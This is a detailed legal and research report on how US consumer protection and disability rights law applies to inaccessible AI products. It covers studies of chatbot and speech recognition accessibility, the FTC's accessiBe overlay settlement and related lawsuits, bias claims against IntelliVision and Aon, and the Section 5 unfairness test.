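# How US consumer protection and disability rights law applies to inaccessible AI products

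## How AI products exclude disabled people, and which laws could apply

A product is accessible when people with disabilities can perceive, operate and understand it, with assistive technology if they use it. No US federal statute sets accessibility requirements specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) products, so disabled people who encounter inaccessible ones have to rely on older, more general civil rights and consumer protection law. The main civil rights law is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which forbids employers, public bodies and many private businesses to discriminate on the basis of disability. The main consumer protection provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and its 2025 complaint *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*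 cited an estimate that up to one in four American adults has a disability.

### Four kinds of failure

Some AI products have an interface that a disabled person cannot operate. For example, a customer who uses a screen reader, software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille, types a question into a store's chat window. The reply appears on the screen, but the screen reader does not announce it because the page's code does not signal that new text has arrived, so the customer cannot tell that the store has answered.

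In other products, the controls work but the spoken or written exchange fails. When a man who stutters repeats the first sound of a drug's name on a pharmacy's automated phone line, the system may read back the wrong drug or start talking before he finishes the word. An assistant may also answer a blind user by referring to "the green button". The answer may be correct, but the user can't act on it.

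Vendors also claim that their products fix accessibility problems when they do not. For example, a small online shop might pay a monthly fee for an overlay, a plug-in that changes how a website looks or behaves without permanently changing its code. The vendor promises that the site will meet accessibility standards, but blind customers still cannot use the menus. The FTC brought its case against accessiBe over similar claims.

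Finally, an automated decision can disadvantage disabled people even if they can use every screen. Suppose an employer's software scores recorded job interviews partly on the pace and fluency of speech. An applicant whose cerebral palsy affects their speech gets a low score for a job that involves hardly any talking, and probably never learns why.

### Screen readers and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines

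A screen reader works from a page's code, not the picture on the screen. It goes through the page in order and announces the links, text boxes, headings and buttons. Blind people commonly use JAWS or NVDA on Windows and VoiceOver on Apple devices. If a button shows a paper clip but has no name in the code, the user hears "button" and has to guess what it does.

Chat products add a difficulty for screen reader users because the text changes while the page stays the same. The remedy is well known. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people learn to read charts, describes a chat window that the researchers built and tested with a blind co-author. The window used hidden "live regions", parts of a page whose text the screen reader speaks as soon as it changes, to announce that the AI was thinking and then read out the reply. Each message also had a heading, so that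 users could jump from one message to the next, and a spoken label for who was talking.

The usual standard for accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body. WCAG has four principles: content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robust content works reliably with different browsers and assistive technologies. Each principle has testable rules called success criteria. Criterion 2.1.1, for example, requires that people can operate all content with a keyboard, which a tester can check by trying to reach and use every control without a mouse.

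Each criterion belongs to one of three levels. Level A covers the most basic requirements, Level AA adds more that most web developers can still meet, and Level AAA adds the hardest, some of which certain content cannot satisfy. A site must meet every applicable Level A criterion to claim AA. Level AA is the usual legal benchmark. Federal agencies must meet it under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, and the Department of Justice (DOJ) chose it for the web content of state and local governments. No federal regulation specifies a standard for private businesses, but most courts that have considered the question look to WCAG, according to disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold's website, LFLegal.

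### Why a scan cannot establish conformance

WCAG requires every element of a site to satisfy every criterion that applies to it, so one failure is enough to disprove conformance. A clean result from an automated checker is much weaker evidence that the site conforms. A rule-based checker can detect that an image has a text description, but not whether the description fits the image. It also examines a page in only one state, and many barriers appear only after the user opens a menu or sends a message.

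Some AI chat products have accessibility flaws. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025) first ran two automated tools on ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity. Google's Lighthouse gave all four an accessibility score above 90%, but WAVE found form controls without labels on every page except Gemini's.

Three blind and two sighted accessibility experts then tried the products. The blind testers had more than twenty years' experience with Windows screen readers. The testers wrote a prompt, read the reply, asked a follow-up question, and copied an answer for use elsewhere. ChatGPT and Copilot read their replies aloud automatically. Gemini announced only that it had responded, and Perplexity did not read the reply at all, so users of both had to find the text with a series of keyboard commands. Copilot did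 not indicate that it was working while it generated a reply. All four products had a copy button, but none indicated which reply the button would copy.

The testers still judged all four products generally usable. Because the study relied on five experts and the products change from month to month, its results describe early 2025 and may not hold today. The gap between automated scores and users' experience should persist. Gemini did best on WAVE's labels and scored above 90% on Lighthouse, but a blind user still had to search for its answer.

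Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025) found a similar gap on a larger scale in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*. They examined 106 working chatbots in customer service, health care, education and other fields, using three automated tools and guided manual inspection. The chatbots had an average Lighthouse accessibility score of 87 out of 100, yet more than 80% had at least one critical accessibility problem.

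Checkers can also contradict one another. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) includes a comparison of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, with Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Bard passed one checker, AChecker, but another, WAVE, flagged 26 problems in its ARIA code, the attributes that tell assistive technology what an element is and does. ChatGPT failed AChecker, but WAVE flagged no ARIA problems. Either report alone would have misled a lawyer about both products, which is why serious audits mix methods. Google combined manual checks, automated tools and tests with the screen reader NVDA for its *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025), a type of document that vendors prepare for institutional buyers.

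### Barriers that come and go

User reports from 2026 suggest that access to chat products has improved but is still unreliable. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans who use generative AI with a screen reader. Participants said accessibility had improved significantly over time, but they also described unlabeled prompt fields and copy functions that did not work. When the interface failed, they could not use the product at all, however good the model was. One participant could hear the answer but could not find it again to copy it.

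Updates can break accessibility features that worked in earlier versions. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, participants said that buttons shifted between labeled and unlabeled, so they had to relearn the tools with every update. In July 2026, a paying ChatGPT subscriber posted *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple devices. The subscriber wrote that major features had become effectively unavailable to blind users, although sighted people could apparently still select them with a mouse. That is one person's account, but it is consistent with the study. These changes matter in law because a plaintiff may have to prove a barrier that the company has since removed, or that has come back.

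Blind programmers also encounter barriers in AI coding tools, which employers increasingly expect them to use. In *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque and Csallner (2026) searched the public bug trackers and forums of GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenCode up to June 2026. Keywords matched 2,652 candidate reports, and three language models all classified 600 of them as concerning visual accessibility. The two researchers checked 50 of the 600 by hand and confirmed 47. The largest group, 262 reports, dealt with screen readers and other assistive technology. These counts do not measure how often the tools fail, since a tool with many vocal users collects more complaints than a worse one with few.

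### Speech that the software gets wrong

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the person spoke. Current systems stay below 5% on typical speech.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles of speech that often accompanies cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). It used 732 recordings from eight speakers and did not adapt the services to each speaker, so the conditions resembled ordinary customer use. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2%. For severe dysarthria, every service exceeded 51%, or more than one error for every two words.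 Telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe word for word reduced its error rate in the severe group from 60.1% to 52.9%, which is still too high for most purposes. The sample was small, and newer models have replaced some of those tested. The gap between mild and severe dysarthria still matters, because a company that tested its product only on mildly affected speakers would conclude that it had no problem.

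A much larger test gave better averages. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, ran 25 systems on 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system had an error rate of 13.4%, and rates rose sharply with severity. Giving the models the speaker's diagnosis did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. Extra training on impaired speech cut one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data.

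Training on a single voice can also work. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) used a few hundred recordings and consumer hardware to adapt OpenAI's open model Whisper to the speech of Condado, who has cerebral palsy. The error rate on 100 new utterances fell from 30% to 12%. So a good part of the failure comes from what developers chose to train on. This matters to any legal argument about whether a company could reasonably have done better, although it would be odd to expect each customer to do the training, as Condado did.

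What counts as an error in transcribing stuttered speech depends on how the transcript will be used. If someone says "I I want to go", a dictation program should probably drop the repetition, while a speech therapist needs it. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) therefore scored 11 openly available models on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter, once against the words they said and once against the words they meant. On intended words, which matter for a phone line or a voice assistant, the best model had an error rate of 13.9% and Whisper's was 16.1%. Whisper transcribed one speaker's "you're a bully", spoken with repetitions, as "your your bullet". The study included no fluent speakers, so it does not measure how much worse the models perform for people who stutter than for others.

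Voice agents can also fail by interrupting users. In tests on disfluent speech, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) recorded interruptions in 13.5% of turns for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, 25.5% for Grok and 47.9% for Ultravox. The benchmark covers disfluency in general and gives no separate rate for people who stutter. They are probably interrupted more often, but this is a guess.

### Websites that AI writes

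The failures spread further when businesses use AI to build their own sites. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), Huq, Haider and colleagues had three coding agents, running on four language models, build 90 websites from plain-language instructions: a course catalog, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. They then used a script to go through each site's pages and functions, running three automated accessibility checkers along the way.

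All 90 sites had accessibility violations, with an average of 80 interface elements per site breaking a WCAG criterion. Every site failed the Level AA rule on contrast between text and background, and many had form fields without proper names or charts that assistive technology could not read. Yet 80 of the 90 passed every test of whether they followed the instructions, so an owner clicking through the finished site would probably have noticed nothing wrong. No agent ran an accessibility check unprompted, though about half of those with readable reasoning had mentioned accessibility.

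Three blind testers also tried one site of each type. They reported 10, 7 and 5 problems on the meal planner, where the checkers had flagged 15 elements. They reported 2, 2 and 3 problems on the travel journal, where the checkers had flagged 25. The number of violations therefore seems to be a poor guide to how hard a site is to use.

Huq and colleagues then gave the agents ready-made accessibility instructions for 24 of the sites. The average accessibility score rose from 88 to 92 out of 100, but still no site was fully accessible, and the score for working functions dropped from 97 to 78. Instructions on contrast alone improved accessibility about as much and lowered the function score by only three points. Some repairs created new barriers. Agents wrote longer hidden labels that no longer matched the visible words, which may help a blind visitor but hinder someone who operates the site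 by speaking the name of a button.

### Exclusion, deception and who answers for them

A civil rights case depends on whether an employer, public body or business excluded a disabled person or treated them worse. It does not require a lie or a purchase. A consumer protection case depends on whether a company misled its customers or injured them in a way they could not reasonably avoid, and it need not involve disability.

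The shop with the useless overlay shows that deception and exclusion can affect different people. The vendor misled the shop owner, who paid for the product and has a consumer protection grievance against the vendor. The blind customer paid the vendor nothing and may never have seen its advertising, but has a civil rights grievance against the owner because the shop excluded them. A company that sells an inaccessible chatbot and makes no claims about accessibility has probably deceived nobody, so a consumer protection case would have to rest on the harder argument that the product is unfair.

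Which laws apply also depends on whether the defendant is the AI system's developer, which builds it, or its deployer, which uses it on customers or applicants. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. More often they are separate, as when a software company sells a scoring tool to an employer, or a store puts its own name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model. Civil rights duties mostly depend on the relationship with the disabled person, so they tend to fall on the deployer. In hiring, *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) notes that the employer is responsible for reasonable accommodations when it uses AI. Consumer protection law reaches the developer more easily, through the products it sells and the claims it makes.

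This division can leave the deployer responsible for a defect that it may be unable to see or fix, while the developer, who could fix it once for everyone, has no direct dealings with the people the defect excludes. Colorado's legislature tried to address this problem in its 2024 AI statute, which as enacted gave developers and deployers separate duties.

The table sets out the main routes. A "UDAP statute" is a state law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices.

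| Failure | Legal route | Who enforces | What they must show | What a win brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable interface, or a system that cannot understand or answer the user | ADA Title III (private businesses open to the public) | DOJ; the excluded person | Denial of equal access by a business that the title covers | Court order and attorney's fees; damages and civil penalties only if DOJ sues |
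| Same | ADA Title II (state and local government) and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act (recipients of federal money) | DOJ and funding agencies; the excluded person | Exclusion from a public or federally funded program | Court order; damages, in most courts only for intentional discrimination; possible loss of funds under Section 504 |
| Same | Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act (federal agencies) | The excluded employee or member of the public | A federal agency bought or uses inaccessible technology | An order against the agency, not the vendor |
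| Same | Section 5, unfairness | FTC only | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Order to stop; penalties for breaking it; refunds in some cases |
| Accessibility product that does not work | Section 5, deception | FTC only | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choice | Same as for unfairness |
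| Same | State UDAP statutes | State attorney general; often the buyer | A deceptive or unfair practice; private plaintiffs usually need a loss | Court order and penalties; damages for buyers, in some states multiplied |
| Adverse automated decision in hiring | ADA Title I | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; DOJ for state and local employers; the applicant | A criterion that screens out disabled people and that the job does not require, or refusal of a reasonable accommodation | Job, back pay, capped damages |
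| Adverse automated decision in housing | Fair Housing Act | Department of Housing and Urban Development; DOJ; the applicant | Worse treatment, or an unjustified worse effect on disabled people (disparate impact) | Damages, court order, civil penalties |
| Exclusion or adverse decision | State civil rights statutes | State agencies; in many states the injured person | Often much the same as under the ADA; some cover more businesses | Court order; damages in some states |

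The biggest difference between these routes is who can bring a case. A blind user can complain to the FTC about a chatbot but cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, so a case goes ahead only if the agency brings it. Under Title III of the ADA, the same user can sue directly, but courts disagree on whether a business that exists only online is a "public accommodation", the kind of private business Title III covers. A user who wins a private Title III suit can get the product fixed and recover legal fees, but gets no compensation for the months without it.

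Another weakness is that UDAP statutes usually apply after the harm and impose no duty to audit a system or assess its effects beforehand, as Babwah Brennen and colleagues point out. The FTC's power under Section 5 has much the same limits. If a chat window loses its labels in one update and regains them in the next, a remedy that arrives a year or two later may have nothing left to fix.

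## False claims about accessibility and bias

The FTC has used Section 5's ban on deception against a seller of accessibility software. A deception case depends on what the seller told buyers and what evidence it had at the time, and investigators can find much of this in the seller's own advertising and files.

### What makes a claim deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that any particular customer believed the claim.

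The analysis starts with what the advertisement claims. Some claims are express, such as "makes your website compliant", and others are implied by the wording, pictures and layout together. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a statement can be literally true and still deceptive. For example, accessiBe advertises on a page for business partners that no customer has ever lost a court case because its widget failed to support a site's accessibility. That could be true even if many customers had paid to settle such cases. If shop owners reasonably took the statement to mean that the widget would spare them the cost of a lawsuit, the FTC could judge it by that meaning.

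The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable member of the claim's audience would understand it. The typical buyer of an overlay is a small business with no accessibility expert, and it has no reason to doubt that one line of code makes any site compliant, though an expert would. Materiality is usually easy to show, because the FTC presumes that sellers make express claims to influence buyers. Compliance is also the reason businesses buy overlays.

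A seller must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Buyers assume that a company promising a measurable result has checked, so making the promise without evidence is deceptive even if it later proves true. The amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim, the harm a false one would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider adequate. The FTC can allege that a claim is "false or unsubstantiated" and win on either ground. The evidence requirement helps the FTC in cases about AI products because outsiders have difficulty measuring the products' failures, and the seller has to show that it tested them.

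### The promise of compliance within 48 hours

The company accessiBe began selling its overlay, accessWidget, in 2019. Most customers bought the standard plan, at $49 a month or $490 a year. According to the FTC, the company claimed that installing the widget would make a site meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, through a menu that let visitors change features such as fonts, spacing and colors. The company said its AI would handle the remaining 70% within 48 hours, including keyboard navigation and image descriptions, then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. In a video, the former chief executive credited the AI with 80% of the work and the menu with 20%. Because the two sets of figures differ, it is unlikely that both came from measurement.

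The FTC's case rested on manual tests of websites that had installed the widget, including shops, banks, restaurants and medical sites. On some of them, the screen-reader text for pictures of steak included "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". An automated checker would probably have passed these pictures because they had descriptions. On another site, users who relied on a keyboard could not move past the first month in a reservation form.

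The most damaging allegation was that accessiBe advertised its claim while its own tests contradicted it. The company's testers had manually checked sites that used the widget and found errors on nearly all of them, including faults in menus, tables and image descriptions.

The FTC alleged failures "in a number of instances" but did not give a failure rate or the number of sites it had tested. It did not need to, because accessiBe had promised compliance for any website and a single failure breaks WCAG conformance. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of how much the widget helps or hinders on a typical site. The company denied the allegations, describing them in Calcalist's *AccessiBe to pay $1 million in FTC settlement* as based on deficient testing and outdated information from 2019 to 2022. The case settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

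### Reviews that accessiBe paid for

The FTC also objected to how accessiBe spread its claims. The company paid $1,900 for a favorable review on Webdesigner Depot, a site for web designers, and approved the text before publication. Webdesigner Depot didn't disclose the partnership until readers complained, and then only in small print at the end of a long article. The company paid $850 for a similar review on another design site, uxplanet.org, and gave the site the widget for free. It also hired a marketing firm to produce more such articles and push criticism further down Google's search results.

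In some cases, accessiBe asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored". The FTC's complaint describes warnings the company had received about this, probably because what the company knew affects what the agency can recover. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the power the agency had relied on most for refunds did not authorize them. The FTC's remaining ways to recover money usually require that a company broke a rule, or that it knew or should have known its conduct was wrong.

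The complaint had three counts:

- **False or unsubstantiated performance claims:** that the widget makes any website comply with WCAG, and that it keeps the site compliant as content changes.
- **Deceptively formatted advertising:** presenting paid articles as the independent opinions of impartial authors.
- **Failure to disclose material connections:** not telling readers that accessiBe had paid for the articles or had helped to write, edit or approve them.

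All three concern people choosing a product. None alleges that accessiBe harmed the blind visitors who could not use its customers' sites.

### What the order requires and whom it protects

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to accept a settlement with accessiBe. In the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations but agreed to pay $1 million. It may not claim that an automated product can make a website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has competent and reliable evidence that the claim is true. The evidence must come from qualified people working objectively, with methods their profession accepts as accurate.

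The order would still let accessiBe make the claim if it built a tool that passed proper tests. It also bars the company from misrepresenting any material fact about any of its products and from passing off paid endorsements as independent. Before a customer pays, accessiBe must disclose that the widget will not fix barriers on third-party sites, such as an outside checkout or booking page, unless those sites use it too. The company must file a compliance report after one year and report changes in its structure for ten years. According to the FTC, each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. That is much more than the price of a subscription, so the order may deter accessiBe more than the original payment did.

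The conduct terms do not require accessiBe to improve the widget, and its customers' websites will stay as they were unless the owners change them. The $1 million is for refunds to people who bought the product, with any unused money going to related relief or the US Treasury. News reports often call it a fine, but it was small as either a refund or a punishment. The company's home page claimed that 167,743 businesses trusted it. If all of them had been paying customers and had shared the money equally, each would have received about $6.

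Disabled people helped start the case. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and author, was among those who complained to the FTC, according to LFLegal's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025). Lainey Feingold, who runs LFLegal, urged the FTC in a public comment to finalize the order. She argued that the harm went beyond the deceived customers, because the promise of a quick fix kept businesses from repairing their sites and the overlay interfered with tools blind people already used.

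The FTC (2025) replied to commenters on April 21, the day the order became final. Of the two accessibility companies that commented, Accessible Web had asked for more money for customers, and UsableNet wanted the settlement to reflect the wider harm to buyers and the disability community. The FTC told both that the order provided "comprehensive relief overall" and left it unchanged. In its reply to the National Federation of the Blind, which supported the order, the agency acknowledged that deceptive advertising about accessibility products harms blind people.

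Because the case rested on deception, refunds go to the people deceived, here the business owners. Blind customers benefit only if the owners stop relying on the widget and repair their sites. The FTC did not order this and may not have had grounds to in a deception case against the vendor.

### Buyers who sued overlay companies

Some of the deceived businesses have also sued accessiBe. Tribeca Skin Center, a small dermatology practice in New York City, bought accessWidget for $490 in August 2022 and renewed it a year later. In January 2024, a blind person sued the practice because its website was inaccessible even with the widget installed, according to LFLegal's *New Class Action Lawsuit against AccessiBe Overlay Company* (2024). That June, the practice filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against accessiBe in federal court on behalf of itself and similar buyers. Two other businesses,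 Dillon Music and Safe Life Defense, later joined the case, which is now called *Parikh v. accessiBe* after the dermatologist who owns the practice.

Bloomsybox, an online flower delivery service, had a similar experience with UserWay, another overlay company. It subscribed in July 2023 and was facing an ADA lawsuit by December (LFLegal, 2025). UserWay had advertised full ADA and WCAG compliance "from day one" and legal support backed by a guarantee of up to $1 million. When Bloomsybox asked for that support, UserWay replied that monthly subscribers had to upgrade to an annual plan to qualify. Bloomsybox upgraded and received a guide with generic information about the ADA. UserWay closed the request four days after Bloomsybox was served with the lawsuit. Bloomsybox hired its own lawyer and paid to settle.

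These are the buyers' allegations, which judges must accept as true at this early stage. On February 13, 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recommended letting part of the Bloomsybox case go ahead (*Report and Recommendation*). The recommendation takes effect only if the district judge adopts it. On March 31, Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled in *Parikh*, according to the newsletter article *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026).

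| Claim | *Parikh v. accessiBe* (New York ruling) | *Bloomsybox v. UserWay* (Delaware recommendation) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | Dismiss: Bloomsybox did not clearly allege that a contract existed |
| State consumer protection statute | Dismissed: accessiBe sells to businesses, not consumers | Continue |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed: repeats the contract claim | Continue |
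| Federal warranty statute (Magnuson-Moss) | Dismissed: fewer than 100 named plaintiffs | Dismiss: same reason |

The results are nearly opposite, largely because of the vendors' terms of service. In New York, Judge Castel held that the buyers were bound by terms limiting accessiBe's liability to six months of fees or $50, whichever was greater. But New York law does not let a company use a nominal cap to escape liability for gross negligence, and the judge found that the buyers had plausibly alleged gross negligence by claiming that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site. The FTC had made the same allegation public in January 2025. The judge gave the FTC settlement no weight, but the facts the agency uncovered may still help private plaintiffs.

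In Delaware, Bloomsybox argued that UserWay's terms did not bind it. This undermined its contract claim but kept the terms from blocking its other claims. Delaware's consumer fraud statute is also easier to satisfy than ordinary fraud law, because a careless misstatement is enough and the buyer does not have to prove that it relied on the statement. Bloomsybox can seek the price of the subscriptions, the cost of installing the widget and repairing the site, and the cost of defending and settling the ADA case. If it wins, those damages would be much more than a share of the FTC's $1 million.

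The Delaware case also shows that suing an overlay vendor can force a business to contradict its own earlier defense. When the disabled plaintiff sued, Bloomsybox told the New York court that its site was accessible, but to sue UserWay it had to argue that the site was not. UserWay asked the Delaware court to hold Bloomsybox to its earlier position. The judge refused because the first case had settled before any court accepted that position, but a business that won its ADA case on that argument might find it much harder to sue the vendor afterward.

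Bloomsybox also asked the court to order UserWay to tell its subscribers that the product was ineffective. The judge recommended dismissing that request because Bloomsybox now knew what the widget could not do and was unlikely to buy it again, so it faced no future injury that an order could prevent. A buyer may recover its losses but be unable to stop the advertising in federal court. Government agencies do not face that obstacle, which makes the FTC's order valuable even though the refunds were small.

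### Claims that an AI tool is free of bias

Deception law can also apply to a company that sells decision-making software by promising that it treats everyone fairly. The clearest example is the FTC's case against IntelliVision Technologies, which advertised that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and performed with zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that the true number was about 100,000 people and that federal test results undercut the company's claims.

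The FTC announced that the final order, approved 5–0 in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It does not mention disability, but its reasoning would apply equally to a company that advertised a hiring test as fair to disabled applicants without testing it on any. The FTC would only have to show that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim, which is much easier than proving that the test discriminated when the employer or vendor holds all the scores.

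The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) put this kind of argument to the FTC in May 2024. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) concerns Aon, a consulting company that sells tests to employers and reports giving more than 30 million of them a year. Aon advertised its tests as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact". The ACLU argued that three of its products were likely to disadvantage disabled applicants:

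- **ADEPT-15** is a personality test. The ACLU alleged that it scores traits closely related to the criteria for diagnosing autism and to the effects of depression and anxiety. One item asks applicants how far they agree with a statement about reading other people's emotions, according to Legal Dive.
- **vidAssess-AI** scores recorded interviews. It converts speech to text, then marks words and phrases as positive or negative signs of the ADEPT-15 traits. Errors in transcribing disabled people's speech could therefore affect the score.
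- **gridChallenge** is a memory game. Applicants memorize the positions of shapes while doing a distracting task. The ACLU cited reviews of research which found that autistic people score lower on average on tests of working memory.

The evidence on race was stronger than the evidence on disability. Aon reported in its technical documents that Black test-takers scored on average 0.48 standard deviations lower than white test-takers on gridChallenge, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified promise of no adverse impact. The ACLU had no scores broken down by disability, so it had to infer the effect on disabled applicants from the content of the tests and from general research. Aon had described a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to others. One case study is weak support for the claim that a whole range of tests is free of bias, especially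 since applicants often do not disclose a disability, but the FTC would have to consider it.

One of Aon's statements may have misled disabled applicants themselves. In a guide for test takers, Aon wrote that there was "no possibility of bias" during the test or in the evaluation of answers. The ACLU argued that applicants who believed this might not realize they needed to ask for an accommodation, such as a different form of assessment. The guide mentioned special arrangements only for problems such as visual or motor impairments, and it did not warn that a test might measure something that a disability affects. An autistic applicant could read the guide, take the test as offered and lose the job without ever asking for an alternative.

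An FTC case based on the ACLU's complaint against Aon would use deception law more directly for disabled people than the accessiBe case, where the false claims were aimed at business owners. Applicants still could not sue under Section 5 themselves. The FTC has not publicly acted on the complaint and can leave it unanswered indefinitely. The ACLU has also filed discrimination charges against Aon and an employer with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can act on the hiring decision itself.

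### AI performance claims since 2025

The accessiBe case began under Lina Khan, the FTC's Democratic chair, and ended under her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson. The agency has continued to pursue false claims about AI under him. In February 2025, it finalized an order requiring DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In August 2025, the agency sued Air AI over claims about its software's ability to replace human sales staff and about how much buyers could earn with it.

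The most useful of these cases for disabled people may be the one against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting text written by AI. The FTC alleged that the tool had been built for academic writing and that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. The agency finalized its order in August 2025. A speech recognition company could make the same mistake by advertising 98% accuracy after testing only typical speakers. Alsayegh and Masood found that every service they tested had an error rate of about 50% or higher on severely dysarthric speech. The FTC has not brought a case like this, but if ordinary customers would take the figure to cover people like them, a customer with cerebral palsy would have a good argument that the claim was misleading.

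In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson had voted against that case, which concerned what customers might do with the tool, but he voted for the accessiBe settlement. The current FTC therefore seems willing to punish a seller's own false claims but reluctant to hold it responsible for other harms that its product makes possible. That helps cases like the one against accessiBe more than arguments that depend on a product's effects.

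### Companies that promise nothing

Deception law barely applies to a company that makes no claims about accessibility, which gives companies a reason to say nothing. A developer that publishes a detailed accessibility report for institutional buyers takes on more legal risk than a competitor that publishes nothing, because the report contains specific statements that the FTC could check. The FTC can reduce this risk for honest companies by pursuing only significant errors, but it cannot treat a competitor's silence as a claim.

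Section 5 also covers some omissions, as the FTC explained in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. A seller deceives buyers by telling a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because it leaves out necessary facts. A seller can also deceive buyers by saying nothing when the circumstances imply that a product meets a basic standard buyers expect of its kind. The FTC does not treat silence as deception when it carries no particular meaning, which is called a pure omission.

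The half-truth argument is sound when a company has made a specific claim. The FTC alleged that accessiBe promised its widget would make any website compliant, but disclosed only in its terms of service and other obscure places that fixing PDFs, audio or video required extra services. In *Bloomsybox*, the buyer alleged that UserWay promised fewer lawsuits while withholding how often its customers were sued. The same argument would apply to an AI company that advertised "works with your screen reader" if screen readers could read its app's menus but not the answers.

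A general claim that a product is "for everyone" is a much weaker basis for a deception case. Courts call vague boasts puffery and do not treat them as factual claims, because reasonable buyers do not rely on them. The Delaware judge held that UserWay's promises went beyond puffery because they were specific and measurable. "AI for everyone" is not specific or measurable, and most people would read it as an ambition or as a statement that the product is not just for programmers. The argument would be stronger if the advertisement showed a blind person using the product. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and blind viewers would reasonably conclude that they could use the product.

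Under the argument from basic expectations, someone who pays for a chat app might reasonably expect it to work with the screen reader built into their phone or computer, as they expect it to work with the keyboard. But the test depends on what consumers actually expect, and blind people have encountered so many unlabeled buttons that a company could argue they do not assume a new app will work. If a court accepted this, companies could use the widespread inaccessibility they contributed to as a defense. No court appears to have ruled on the question for AI products, and survey evidence of what blind buyers expect would help whoever brings the first case.

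The FTC may also be reluctant to bring such a case for practical reasons. Under its 1983 policy, it looks closely before challenging a claim about an inexpensive, frequently bought product that consumers can easily evaluate. A blind user often discovers within minutes that a chat app does not read out its replies, and may have paid nothing for it. By contrast, the owner of a website with an overlay usually can't see the failure. The FTC has a stronger reason to intervene when a subscriber has paid for a year or built their work around an app, and an update then makes it unusable.

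Even in *International Harvester*, the FTC decided that the company's silence about a risk of serious burns was not deceptive. It still found the company liable because failing to warn farmers was unfair.

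## Whether an inaccessible AI product is an unfair practice

An FTC case against a company that promises nothing about accessibility would probably have to rest on unfairness. Congress added the current test to the FTC Act in 1994 as 15 U.S.C. 45(n), and govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, carries the text. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
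- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may also consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. It could cite the ADA to show that Congress disapproves of excluding disabled people, but it would still have to prove all three conditions.

### A phone line that cannot understand a caller

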